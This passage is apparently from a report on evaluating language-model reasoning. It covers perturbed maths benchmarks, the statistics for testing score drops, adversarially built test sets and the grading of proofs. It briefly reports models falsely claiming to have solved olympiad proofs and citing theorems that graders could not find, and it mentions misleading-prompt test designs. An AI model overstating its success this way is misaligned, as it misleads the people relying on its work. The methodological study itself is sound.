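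Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview. Most did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88.0% to 82.1%, while GPT-4o hardly changed. Changing the numbers in a question lowered scores more than changing the names. They suggested contamination as one cause, but also proposed a much broader hypothesis, that current models cannot reason logically and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data. Papers such as *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) still cite the drops as a sign of memorisation.

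Mirzadeh and colleagues also thought it striking that the same model's score varied so much among the 50 parallel tests, by about 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a statistical critique published through a machine-learning conference, shows that this is ordinary sampling noise. If a model has probability p of solving each question, its score on N questions has a standard deviation of

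√[p(1 − p) / N]

If a model has an 82.1% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, its score on a 100-question test has a standard deviation of 3.8 points. Across 50 such tests, the expected gap between the best and worst scores is about 17 points, slightly more than Mirzadeh and colleagues observed.

### Testing whether a drop is real

The fall in the average needs a statistical test too. When each variant has a matching original, the tester should look at the questions on which the model's result changed. Suppose that a model answers 1,000 originals and one variant of each:

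| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 655 | 45 |
| **Original wrong** | 15 | 285 |

Accuracy falls from 70% to 67%. The 940 questions with the same result both times say nothing about whether the change did harm. If it did none, the other 60 should split about evenly between losses and gains. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

(lost − gained)² / (lost + gained) = (45 − 15)² / (45 + 15) = 15

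The threshold at the usual 5% level is 3.84, so a result of 15 is strong evidence of a real drop (p ≈ 0.0001). The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 1.5 to 4.5 points. The drop would not be significant in a test that treated the two scores as coming from unrelated questions.

The same fall of 3 points could come from 180 losses and 150 gains. The statistic would then be 900 / 330 = 2.7, below the threshold. A model that changes its answers that often is unreliable, but the tester could not conclude that the variants were harder for it. Both counts are therefore worth publishing.

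Some robustness scores leave out the gains. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) take only the questions that a model first answered correctly and calculate its share of right answers on three rewordings of each. In the example above, one rewording per question would give a score of 655 / 700, or 93.6%, whether the model gained 15 questions or 150. They exclude the other questions so that a model gets no credit for being consistently wrong. However, a model that sometimes answers correctly by luck will lose points even if the rewording has no effect.

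McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent, but 50 versions of one template are related. A model that misunderstands the template will probably fail most of them. The GSM-Symbolic data therefore contain far less information than 5,000 separate questions would. The ICLR Blogposts analysis had no results for individual questions, so it compared the totals with an unpaired test. Only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. The combined results from all the models gave weak evidence of a decline.

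Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the experiment on 20 of the models, which gave them the missing results. They fitted a statistical model that lets each template t have its own difficulty uₜ:

log-odds of a right answer = b₀ + b₁ × variant + b₂ × γ + uₜ

"Variant" is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, so b₁ measures the effect of the change. γ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits in the question. For the jar problem, γ is about 1.56 with the numbers 9, 2 and 2, and about 4.56 with 90, 20 and 20, although both versions are solved the same way.

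Without γ in the formula, performance changed significantly for 8 of the 20 models. Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said otherwise. When Długosz and colleagues accounted for this, the change was no longer significant for 4 of the 8 models. Trouble with arithmetic can look like weak reasoning. The small model phi-2, for example, did significantly worse on the new versions when it worked in words, but not when it wrote a short program and left the calculation to the computer.

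These results undermine the claim that scores drop for all models, but they don't show that the other 12 models were unaffected. A score on 100 original questions is uncertain by several points, so the test could easily miss a real drop of 2 or 3 points. All 20 models were also small, with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and none was recent.

### Irrelevant additions

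A second test by Mirzadeh and colleagues, GSM-NoOp, produced drops in accuracy far too large to be chance. It adds a statement to each question that sounds relevant but should not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The right total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

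All 25 models did significantly worse on GSM-NoOp, which adds a distracting statement to each question. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, and Phi-3-mini lost over 65%. The models generally did no better when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the distracting statement. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models turn statements into operations without understanding them.

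Another explanation is that the added statements are not always irrelevant. Apple did not release GSM-NoOp, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a reconstruction. Claude Opus 4.6 added a distracting statement to each of 1,000 questions, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 judged that the statement could not reasonably affect the answer in only 117 of these. One statement it rejected was that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could well change his total. One it accepted mentioned a discount for buying 50 or more of an item, in a question about a smaller purchase.

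On the full set, the drops were close to those in the original study. On the 117 audited questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of these losses was statistically distinguishable from zero. GPT-4o's drop disappeared even though the model dates from 2024 and was in the original study. This suggests that the choice of distracting statements explains most of the difference, and that the experiment shows little about progress between 2024 and 2026. The post instead presents the result as evidence that the old finding no longer describes leading models.

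The audit is open to question because its auditors disagreed about which statements to pass. Claude Opus, the second auditor, passed 36% of them, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, and their agreement beyond chance was low (0.32, where 1 is perfect). The losses were not statistically significant with either auditor, but 117 questions are too few to rule out a drop of several points. Ambiguity also does little to justify the kiwi answer, because Oliver still has the small kiwis even if a pupil might guess that the teacher mentioned them for a reason.

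In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) tested CatAttack, which adds obviously irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems, such as "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives". The researchers found these sentences with an automatic search that tested candidates on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, and then tried them on reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. They reported that the additions made errors more than 300% more likely. This is evidence that irrelevant text could distract early reasoning models, but the 300% figure is a relative increase. If a model normally gets 1% of problems wrong, quadrupling its errors would lower its accuracy by only 3 percentage points.

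Later tests suggest distracting material has become a smaller problem for the strongest models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) makes increasingly strong changes to the 100 questions on which GSM-Symbolic is based. Only one tested model, the small, older GPT-4o-mini, collapsed when the questions contained distracting material. The sharpest failures came from questions with an impossible premise, where a model should say there is no answer.

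*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changes the text structure of AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 in 13 ways. On average, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell much more for models with freely downloadable weights, and some, including Qwen3, scored 0% on certain changes. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but the paper attributes this to refusals, which leave a user without an answer but are not evidence that the model is bad at mathematics.

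### Changes that require a different solution

All these changes leave the method of solution the same. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) compares such simple changes with hard ones, which keep most of the wording but make the original method fail. It contains 279 altered problems of each kind, all based on the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems. In the jar problem, a simple change would be to have 3 boxes of 5 jars. A hard change would be to have the second box hold twice as many jars as the first. The answer is then 9 + 2 + 4 = 15, but a model that uses the old method will still answer 13.

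On the hard set, o1-mini lost 16.49 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost 12.9, although both were reasoning models. The paper describes a form of memorisation in which a model applies a method it has learned without checking whether the method still fits. This differs from recalling an answer, and changing only the numbers in a question would not expose it.

But *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) notes that the change makes the hard problems more complex to solve, so even a model that had never seen the originals might do worse. The wrong answers help to separate the two causes. A model that answers 13 to the altered jar problem has probably reused the old method, while one that answers 14 probably made some other mistake.

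GSM-Symbolic has a milder version of the same difficulty. In one template, the task is to find the cost of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 after that, which comes to $31. A harder version lowers the price again after 25 minutes, and the hardest also includes a discount on large bills. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that scores fell as they added such conditions, and they took this as support for their view that models match patterns. But the ICLR Blogposts critique points out that each extra step is also another chance to make an arithmetic error. A model that gets each operation right 98% of the time will get three in a row right 94% of the time, and six in a row 89%.

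Results for o1-mini can't be used to judge the leading models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the corrected FrontierMath problems makes it hard to believe that such models rely on memorised methods for school competition problems. This evidence is indirect, however, because FrontierMath does not pair each problem with an altered version.

### An untested proposal for MMLU

Another way to alter a test is to put wrong advice in the prompt. *Truth Behind the Scene* (Pham, 2025), a two-page proposal at the AI conference AAAI, suggests two methods of this kind for a subset of MMLU. The methods are meant to separate understanding of a subject from test-taking strategies, such as favouring a particular answer letter.

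Adversarial counterfactual prompting puts an instruction before the question to prioritize surface patterns over subject knowledge and to assume that the longest, most detailed answer is usually correct. An unfinished sentence after the four options names one of them, and the model is meant to complete it with the word "Correct". Pham expects models that rely on test-taking strategies to do poorly.

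The other method, adversarial chain of thought, gives the model faulty reasoning. Pham's example starts with A > B and B > C, then adds the step "we can assume A = C". The model must then evaluate the question step by step "given the reasoning above". A sound reasoner should reject the false step and conclude that A is greater than C.

Pham reports no results and says that neither method has been fully tested. The counterfactual method also has a design flaw. A model that knows the subject perfectly may pick the longest option because the prompt told it to, and its lower score would then measure obedience. Pham argues that more logical errors would indicate that the prompt was forcing models to reason more deeply, but they could equally indicate that it had misled them. A better experiment would ask each question three times: with no instruction, with a harmless instruction of the same length,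 and with the misleading one. It would also include questions on which the longest option is right. The chain-of-thought method is more promising because correcting a false step is useful in itself, but it tests how a model responds to someone else's reasoning and does not show how the model reaches its own answers.

### What a drop can prove

A significant drop proves that the change affected the model's score. To find out why, the tester needs a further comparison:

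| Possible cause | Comparison that would support it |
|---|---|
| Memorisation | Models whose training data are older than the benchmark show no drop |
| Distraction | The drop shrinks when the prompt warns that some information may be irrelevant |
| Harder arithmetic | The drop shrinks when the model can use a calculator or write code |
| Ambiguity | Careful people disagree about the answer to the variant |
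| Refusal | The failed responses contain no attempt at an answer |

To account for memorisation, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data are older than GSM8K, and found hardly any difference between their results on the old and new problems. This supports the claim that the two sets are equally hard, but both models were weak, so the result is less informative than a similar one from a strong model would be. The causes of a drop can also combine. In the study by Długosz and colleagues, five of the eight affected models no longer showed a significant drop under any of four other prompt formats. These models may have memorised the original format, but the researchers say they cannot rule out a general sensitivity to format.

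### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a June 2025 paper from Apple that shares several authors with GSM-Symbolic, replaced benchmark questions with puzzles that a program can make steadily harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Software checked every move.

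Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly. The direct models did as well or better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, both kinds solved none. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room to write more. The researchers took this as a sign of a fundamental limit in the models.

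Lawsen replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the larger river-crossing puzzles have no solution. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle is impossible with six or more pairs, so the test gave models a zero for not solving unsolvable puzzles. That objection is decisive for those puzzles. A test could reasonably include impossible puzzles to see whether a model notices, but it would have to give credit for saying so.

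Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi results reflect limits on the length of the output. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to write out all of them. The table assumes 10 tokens per move and a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
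| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0% |

With an output limit of 64,000 tokens, a model cannot write out all the moves for 15 discs, however well it understands the puzzle. The moves for eight discs fit easily, even if the model works through them all in its trace and then repeats them in its answer. The limit therefore explains the zeros for the tallest stacks but not the mistakes on moderate ones. The last column suggests another reason for a sudden collapse. Because the number of moves doubles with each disc, a model with a small, constant error rate per move would appear to fail abruptly.

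Lawsen reported that models could write a short program that solves the puzzle for 15 discs. This shows they could produce the general method, but they may have remembered it, since the program is a standard textbook exercise. Carrying out a thousand moves without a mistake is a different ability that some users need.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) replicated the study in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removed most of the pressure on output length, but the models still struggled at around eight discs. On river crossings that had a solution, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. The original study had therefore found a real weakness on the Tower of Hanoi, but its most dramatic failures, on river crossings, came from questions that had no solution.

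## What changes when a test is built to make the model fail?

A tester who puts new numbers into a template decides on the change before seeing the model's answers, whereas an adversarial tester chooses questions based on what the model gets wrong. Choosing questions this way makes the test hard, but also makes its scores difficult to interpret.

### People write questions until the model errs

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, paid crowdworkers to fool models at natural language inference (NLI). In this task, the model reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. They collected the questions as follows:

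1. A writer receives a passage and a target label, such as "definitely correct", and writes a statement that fits the label.
2. The model labels the statement, and the writer sees the probability it gives to each label.
3. If the model chooses the target label, the writer tries again with the same passage, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in later rounds.
4. If the model chooses another label, two other people check the statement, and a third breaks any tie.
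5. The researchers build the test set from confirmed errors only. They then train a stronger model, partly on the new data, and start another round against it.

One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The writer stated that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model labeled it "neither".

The targets were BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from 2018 and 2019:

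| Round | Target | Apparent errors | Confirmed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.68% | 18.33% |
| 2 | Several copies of RoBERTa | 16.59% | 8.07% |
| 3 | Several copies of RoBERTa with more training | 17.47% | 8.60% |

In the later rounds, slightly more than half of the apparent errors were rejected when checked, so a tester who skipped the check would have roughly doubled the reported error rate. The small rise in the confirmed rate in round 3 probably came from adding fiction, news and court transcripts to the Wikipedia passages. On Wikipedia passages alone, the confirmed rate fell to 6.92%. Nie and colleagues treat a lower error rate as a sign of a better model, but only if the writers are equally skilled and the passages equally difficult.

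Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, turned this procedure into a public website for several language tasks. Their main measure is the validated model error rate:

vMER = model errors confirmed by other people / all examples written

The rate was 33.24% for NLI, 33.74% for answering questions about a passage and 35.00% for judging whether a text is positive or negative. Kiela and colleagues concluded that these tasks were far from solved, but warned against comparing the rates across tasks because the target models and writing interfaces differed. The rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Nearly all of the 170,294 NLI examples appear to come from *Adversarial NLI*, where the combined rate was 9.52%, so the 33.24% probably describes only the newest round.

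### Testers keep only the questions that models fail

Filtering starts from a stock of candidate questions or answer options. For HellaSwag, a 2019 multiple-choice test of common sense, the makers filtered the incorrect answers. One model generated them, another tried to distinguish them from the correct ones, and over several rounds the makers replaced those it detected easily. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies a related method called AFLite. A language model turns each question into a list of numbers. The tester then trains many simple classifiers on random subsets of the data, uses them to predict the answers to the remaining questions, and removes each question that more than a set share of the classifiers get right. The tester repeats this until a round removes few questions.

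Phang and colleagues filtered four existing test sets in this way, using each of 18 models in turn as the filter. On MNLI, an NLI test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. Scores fell because the researchers had removed the questions that such models could answer.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to expert knowledge. Specialists wrote questions in dozens of subjects, using short-answer and multiple-choice formats that software can mark. The organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected those the models answered correctly. Graduate-level reviewers then commented on the surviving questions, and the organisers and other experts gave final approval. The public set has 2,500 questions, and the organisers also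 keep a private set.

*ReThinker* (2026) reports early scores below 10% for most models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, and about 25.4% for the later Grok-4. By April 2026, *FUSE* (2026) found that single responses were right 52.1% of the time on a selection of 649 questions, and still described the benchmark as unsaturated. That figure isn't comparable with the earlier ones, because the selection left out every question that no response answered correctly. All these results predate the leading models of late 2026.

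Phan and colleagues interpret the low scores as evidence of a large gap between models and human experts. The gap may well have been large, but the filter would have produced low scores for the models it used in any case. *ReThinker* reports that 24% of the text-only questions are multiple-choice. If each has five options, random guessing on these alone would score about 5% on the whole text-only set, so differences between models that all scored below 10% meant little.

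The filter also affects the calibration errors that Phan and colleagues report, which are above 70% for every model, meaning that the models' stated confidence was far from their actual accuracy. A model that is 90% confident in each answer and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated. If a tester keeps only the questions it gets wrong, it is still 90% confident on them but never right, so its calibration error is 90 points. The high figures therefore show that models can be confidently wrong on these questions, but are poor evidence about the models' calibration in general.

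### A program searches for failures

Human writers are slow, and a filter can only choose from the questions it receives. Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation*, gave the work to a second language model, the evaluator. Their targets included GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, and their source material included LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The search ran in a loop:

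1. The target model answers the existing multiple-choice questions, and the researchers save its answers and traces.
2. The evaluator reads a sample of these, marked right or wrong, and writes a guess about the target's weaknesses.
3. It writes a new question to test that guess.
4. A judge model checks that the question is correct, difficult and on the subject. Depending on the subject, the judge rejected 40% to 70% of the proposals.
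5. Software compares the question with all earlier ones and rejects it if it is too similar. This removed another 20% to 50%.
6. The target answers the question, and the evaluator uses the result to revise its guess.

On legal questions, the search found that GPT-4o-mini had trouble with long clauses containing several exceptions and with clauses that look alike but differ in wording. These findings are more useful to a developer than a lower score because they suggest what to test or repair next.

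The evaluator wrote harder questions when it could read the target's reasoning traces as well as its answers. A trace can help even if it is unfaithful, because the evaluator needs it only for ideas for new questions. The target's answers to those questions show whether the ideas led to failures.

The procedure depends heavily on the judge model, because a correct answer counts as a failure if the judge approves a question with a wrong answer key. Brown and colleagues therefore asked 20 people to check 20 questions based on TruthfulQA, and the majority agreed with the judge every time. However, the labellers agreed with each other only 71% of the time on average. Agreement on all 20 questions is also compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 14%, and checking questions about popular misconceptions is weak evidence that the legal questions were sound.

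### Found failures and failure rates

Suppose that 500 targeted attempts to make a model fail produce 50 failures (10%), while a random sample of 500 ordinary questions produces 5 (1%). Both rates are correct, but only the 1% estimates how often users will meet a failure, provided that the sample resembles what they ask. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. At 1%, a million such questions would produce about 10,000 wrong answers, whereas the rate from the targeted attempts would predict 100,000.

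The 10% describes the search as much as the model. A more skilled tester might find 200 failures in 500 attempts, and a careless one might find 5. The number of tries matters too. Stanford AIMS Lab, in a textbook chapter on adversarial testing, gives the chance of at least one failure in K independent tries, when each try has probability p of causing one:

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If a model fails on 8% of statements, close to the confirmed error rate in round 2 of *Adversarial NLI*, a writer with ten tries has a 57% chance of finding at least one error. A tester could truthfully report either that the model failed on 8% of statements or that writers beat it on 57% of passages, which sounds far worse. Testers who publish a failure rate therefore need to state what counts as one attempt and how many attempts they allowed.

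Random samples, by contrast, can miss rare failures. If a failure affects one question in 10,000, a random sample of 500 questions has a 95% chance of missing it, but a targeted search might find it quickly. Kiela and colleagues designed Dynabench around such worst cases because people may come to rely on these models in critical systems, where even a rare failure can be serious.

A tester can connect the two kinds of result by measuring how common a discovered weakness is. Suppose the search shows that the model misreads contract clauses with an exception inside another exception. The tester draws a random sample of ordinary questions and finds that 2% involve such clauses. She then tests the model on a random set of these clauses, and it gets 30% wrong. The weakness therefore accounts for 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.6 percentage points of the overall failure rate, more than half of the 1% in the example.

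### Unfairness to the target model

Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly but make unrelated mistakes. If a tester builds a test from the first model's errors, the first model scores 0% and the second about 90%, although they are equally good.

The results of Nie and colleagues contain a real case. They trained both BERT and RoBERTa on the same two older NLI datasets, one of which was SNLI, and tested them on SNLI and on the new test sets:

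| Test set | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 91.3% | 92.6% |
| Round 1, built against BERT | 0% | 47.6% |
| Round 2, built against RoBERTa | 28.9% | 25.4% |
| Round 3, built against RoBERTa | 28.8% | 22.1% |

RoBERTa did slightly better than BERT on the ordinary test and far better on the questions chosen to defeat BERT. It did worse than BERT in rounds 2 and 3, where the questions were chosen to defeat versions of RoBERTa. The difference in round 2 could be chance, but the difference in round 3 is almost four standard errors.

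Phang and colleagues found the same pattern in their larger experiment. When they filtered a test with a model and then ranked all 18 models on what remained, that model usually fell several places and never rose. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. Some of this instability is noise, because after strong filtering all the models scored between about 35% and 45% on MNLI, so a few questions could move a model several places. Testers can thus fail to separate models when scores are bunched near the bottom of the scale, as well as near the top. Phang and colleagues are more cautious about tests that people write against a model, because they had only two such datasets to examine.

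The usual remedy is to use several target models, which helps only if they differ enough. In rounds 2 and 3, Nie and colleagues switched among copies of RoBERTa that had started training from different random settings, so the targets all shared one design. For Dynabench's fourth round of NLI questions, Kiela and colleagues used two models with different designs. They concede that testers cannot account for models that do not exist yet, but assume that a set of different designs is a reasonable approximation if the models are already fairly good at the task. *Humanity's Last Exam* excluded questions that the models of the day could answer, but not those that only later models could answer, so part of the rise in scores since then may come from the filter. A comparison between two models released after the filtering is fairer, unless one is closely related to a model used in the filtering.

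In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) suggest instead an adversarial competition in which testers attack each model separately and compare how hard it is to find valid failures. This way, no model has to answer questions chosen for another model's weaknesses. However, the testers must put the same effort into each model, and the models no longer share a set of questions.

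### Flawed questions survive the filter

A model can be marked wrong on a question because the question is hard or because the answer key is wrong. A filter that keeps every question where the model's answer doesn't match the key will keep both kinds. For example, if 50 of 1,050 draft questions have a wrong key and the model solves 80% of the 1,000 sound ones, the filter keeps 200 sound questions. It also keeps all 50 flawed ones, assuming the model never happens to give the same wrong answer as the key. The share of flawed questions rises from under 5% to 20%. If the model solves 95% of the sound questions, only 50 of those remain, and half of the finished test is flawed.

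Phang and colleagues found a related pattern in real data. In two of their test sets, five people had labelled each question, and these labellers agreed less about the questions that remained when the filter model was stronger. Some of these questions may be mislabelled, but others may be ambiguous or hard enough that people make mistakes.

Audits of *Humanity's Last Exam* suggest that its review process left many flawed questions in place. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside specialists examine all 2,500 questions, along with their answers and reference solutions. Several models also attempted each question eight times to help identify those where the models' answers strongly conflicted with the answer key. Reviewers then accepted 668 questions unchanged (26.7%), approved corrected versions of 1,143 (45.7%), and left 689 (27.6%) as uncertain. Two teams worked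 independently on the corrections, and another group of experts chose between their proposals or combined them.

The other 73% do not necessarily have wrong answers, since many of the uncertain questions need specialist knowledge that the reviewers lacked or depend on unstated assumptions. The models' scores give a rough estimate of how many questions were seriously wrong. On average, eight models gained 7 to 10 points on the corrected benchmark, and 30 to 40 points on the questions whose original wording or answer was faulty. If nearly all the improvement came from those questions, they made up roughly a quarter of the questions compared.

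The audit may have overstated the gain. Reviewers had more reason to look closely at a question when the models' answers differed from the key than when both contained the same mistake, so corrections would raise scores more often than lower them. Zhai and colleagues also work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, although they published their revisions for others to inspect.

A separate review supports the general finding. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close reading of 99 multi-step physics questions from the benchmark. Sixteen of them (16%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 25%) had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

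Even ordinary checkers can remove many false errors, as the *Adversarial NLI* results show. But expert checking may not be enough to answer this objection, since *Humanity's Last Exam* already had two stages of it. Checking also gets harder as the questions do, because a reviewer who can't solve a question has to rely on the question writer's solution. It would help to have another specialist solve each question without seeing the answer key, as was done for the school arithmetic in GSM1k, but few people can do this for a question at the edge of research.

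Bowman and Dahl suggest three ways to handle ambiguous questions: discard them, accept every answer that trustworthy people support, or ask the model to predict how people's answers will divide. Phang and colleagues also favour the last option for questions on which people disagree, because marking by majority vote treats a 3–2 split as unanimous. Predicting the split would suit judgments about everyday language better than physics problems, where a wrong answer key remains wrong however many people accept it.

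### Drift away from the ability of interest

Bowman and Dahl argue that collecting questions that current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Their main concern is coverage. Suppose a model handles ordinary contract clauses well but fails on nested exceptions. A test built from its errors will contain nested exceptions and few ordinary clauses. A later model that handles the exceptions but is worse at ordinary clauses will score higher, even though it may be less useful to a lawyer.

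Adversarial tests can also give developers a bad incentive. A new model can outscore the target model by making fewer errors or merely by making different ones, because the test contains few questions that would expose the new errors. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) describes a similar problem with human writers, who may begin by trying many kinds of reasoning but eventually settle on those that the target finds hardest.

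Bowman and Dahl prefer ordinary test sets that cover the whole task, but these become expensive as models improve. They estimate that a few thousand questions are enough to detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to 81%. A rise from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors, but detecting it takes about 100 times as many questions. At ten labels per question, a set of 500,000 fairly simple NLI questions would cost more than $1 million. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of an adversarial question at about $1.00 for *Adversarial NLI*, compared with $0.50 for an SNLI question. But a tester needs fewer adversarial questions because models get more of them wrong. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether these savings are worth the loss of coverage.

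A test specification can limit that loss. A chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab says it should set out the categories to test, the minimum number of questions in each, the intended spread of difficulty and the marking rules. The chapter concerns attacks on safety training, but the same plan works for knowledge and reasoning. A legal test might require 100 questions on each of ten types of clause, including easy, medium and hard ones. Testers would use the search to find hard questions within each type, so the target's weaknesses would no longer determine which subjects the test covers. Brown and colleagues' check for similar questions does not achieve this by itself, because a set of failures can be varied and still leave out everything the model does well.

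Kiela and colleagues accept that adversarial collection can produce unnatural questions and that writers may concentrate too much on one weakness. They recommend testing models on every earlier round and on good fixed test sets as well as on the newest questions. This makes it more likely that testers will notice when a model has lost an old ability, provided the earlier sets cover that ability. If all of those sets came from searches for failures, they may all omit the same easy questions.

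## How is the correctness of written reasoning graded?

However hard a test's questions are, an answer key checks only the last line. To judge soundness, a grader has to check the steps. Testers use four kinds of grader:

| Grader | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | A marking scheme, and people who could solve the problem themselves | A mark with reasons |
| LLM judge | A prompt, and preferably a reference solution and marking scheme | A mark or verdict, usually with reasons |
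| Process reward model | Training data in which each step has a label | A score for every step |
| Formal proof checker | A proof in a formal language | Acceptance or rejection |

Most of the evidence comes from mathematical proofs. Graders usually read the finished proof and not the reasoning trace that came before it. A high mark therefore shows that the model can produce a sound argument, but its trace may still have been full of mistakes.

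### Experts with a marking scheme

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested 11 reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a school contest that requires full proofs. The best models already matched top human competitors on contests that ask only for numerical answers, such as AIME, one of the qualifying rounds for USAMO.

Each model attempted each problem four times. The four graders had been on their national teams for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or had reached the final stage of selection. Two of them marked each solution independently, out of seven points. The USAMO does not publish a marking scheme, so the graders wrote one for each problem from solutions they had checked. Problem 1 asks for a proof about the digits of nᵏ in base 2n, and its scheme awards points as follows:

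- 1 point for a formula for each digit
- 3 points for rewriting the formula so that it is easy to bound
- 2 points for the bound
- 1 point for choosing a large enough n and finishing the proof

The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42 (30%). Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, and seven of the 11 models averaged 2.0 or less. Those seven produced 168 solutions, only one of which earned full marks.

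The graders also recorded the first serious fault in each solution, which was most often flawed logic. Some models dismissed crucial steps as trivial or assumed that a pattern in small cases would always hold, and Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that the graders could not find. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always claimed to have solved it.

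The experiment has two weaknesses. The graders could not be fully blind to the identities of five models added later, including all four of the top scorers. The experiment also used only six problems. The paper's statistical test separated the top four models from most of the others, but could not rank the models within either group.

### How much of the gap remains

Later tests make it possible to compare final-answer scores with proof scores. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-Bench, which includes 400 short-answer problems and 60 proof problems, 30 of them advanced. Human experts graded the proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a platform run by university researchers that tests models on recent contests, including the 2026 USAMO.

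| Test | Model | Final answers | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-Bench (2025), advanced proofs | Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0% | 65.7% |
| | Grok 4 | 73.1% | 18.6% |
| | GPT-5 | 65.6% | 20.0% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 60.8% | 3.8% |
| MathArena (2026), USAMO proofs | GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |
| | Step 3.5 Flash | 66.1% | 44.6% |

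The two columns come from different problems, so the gap between them is not simply the share of right answers with bad reasoning. The final-answer part of IMO-Bench includes many easier problems. On the benchmark's 30 basic proof problems, GPT-5 scored 59.0%, only 6.6 points below its final-answer score. A tester would have to grade both the answer and the proof for the same problems to isolate the effect of unsound reasoning.

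Proof scores are also noisy. On the 2025 USAMO, Petrov and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 an average of 9.1 points out of 42 (22%) over four attempts, while Luong and colleagues reported 52.4% on the same six problems, apparently from a single attempt. The prompts and graders differed, but chance alone can change such a score substantially, because one more complete proof adds almost 17 percentage points. *Beyond Benchmarks* therefore advises readers to use its proof contests to track the field's progress, not to rank models.

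The top score on the USAMO rose from about 30% on the 2025 problems to 98.2% on the 2026 problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* makes the rise look steeper because it starts from "just below 5%", which it gives as the best score of any model released before the 2025 contest. Petrov and colleagues count Gemini 2.5 Pro among those earlier models, which would put the starting point at about 25%.

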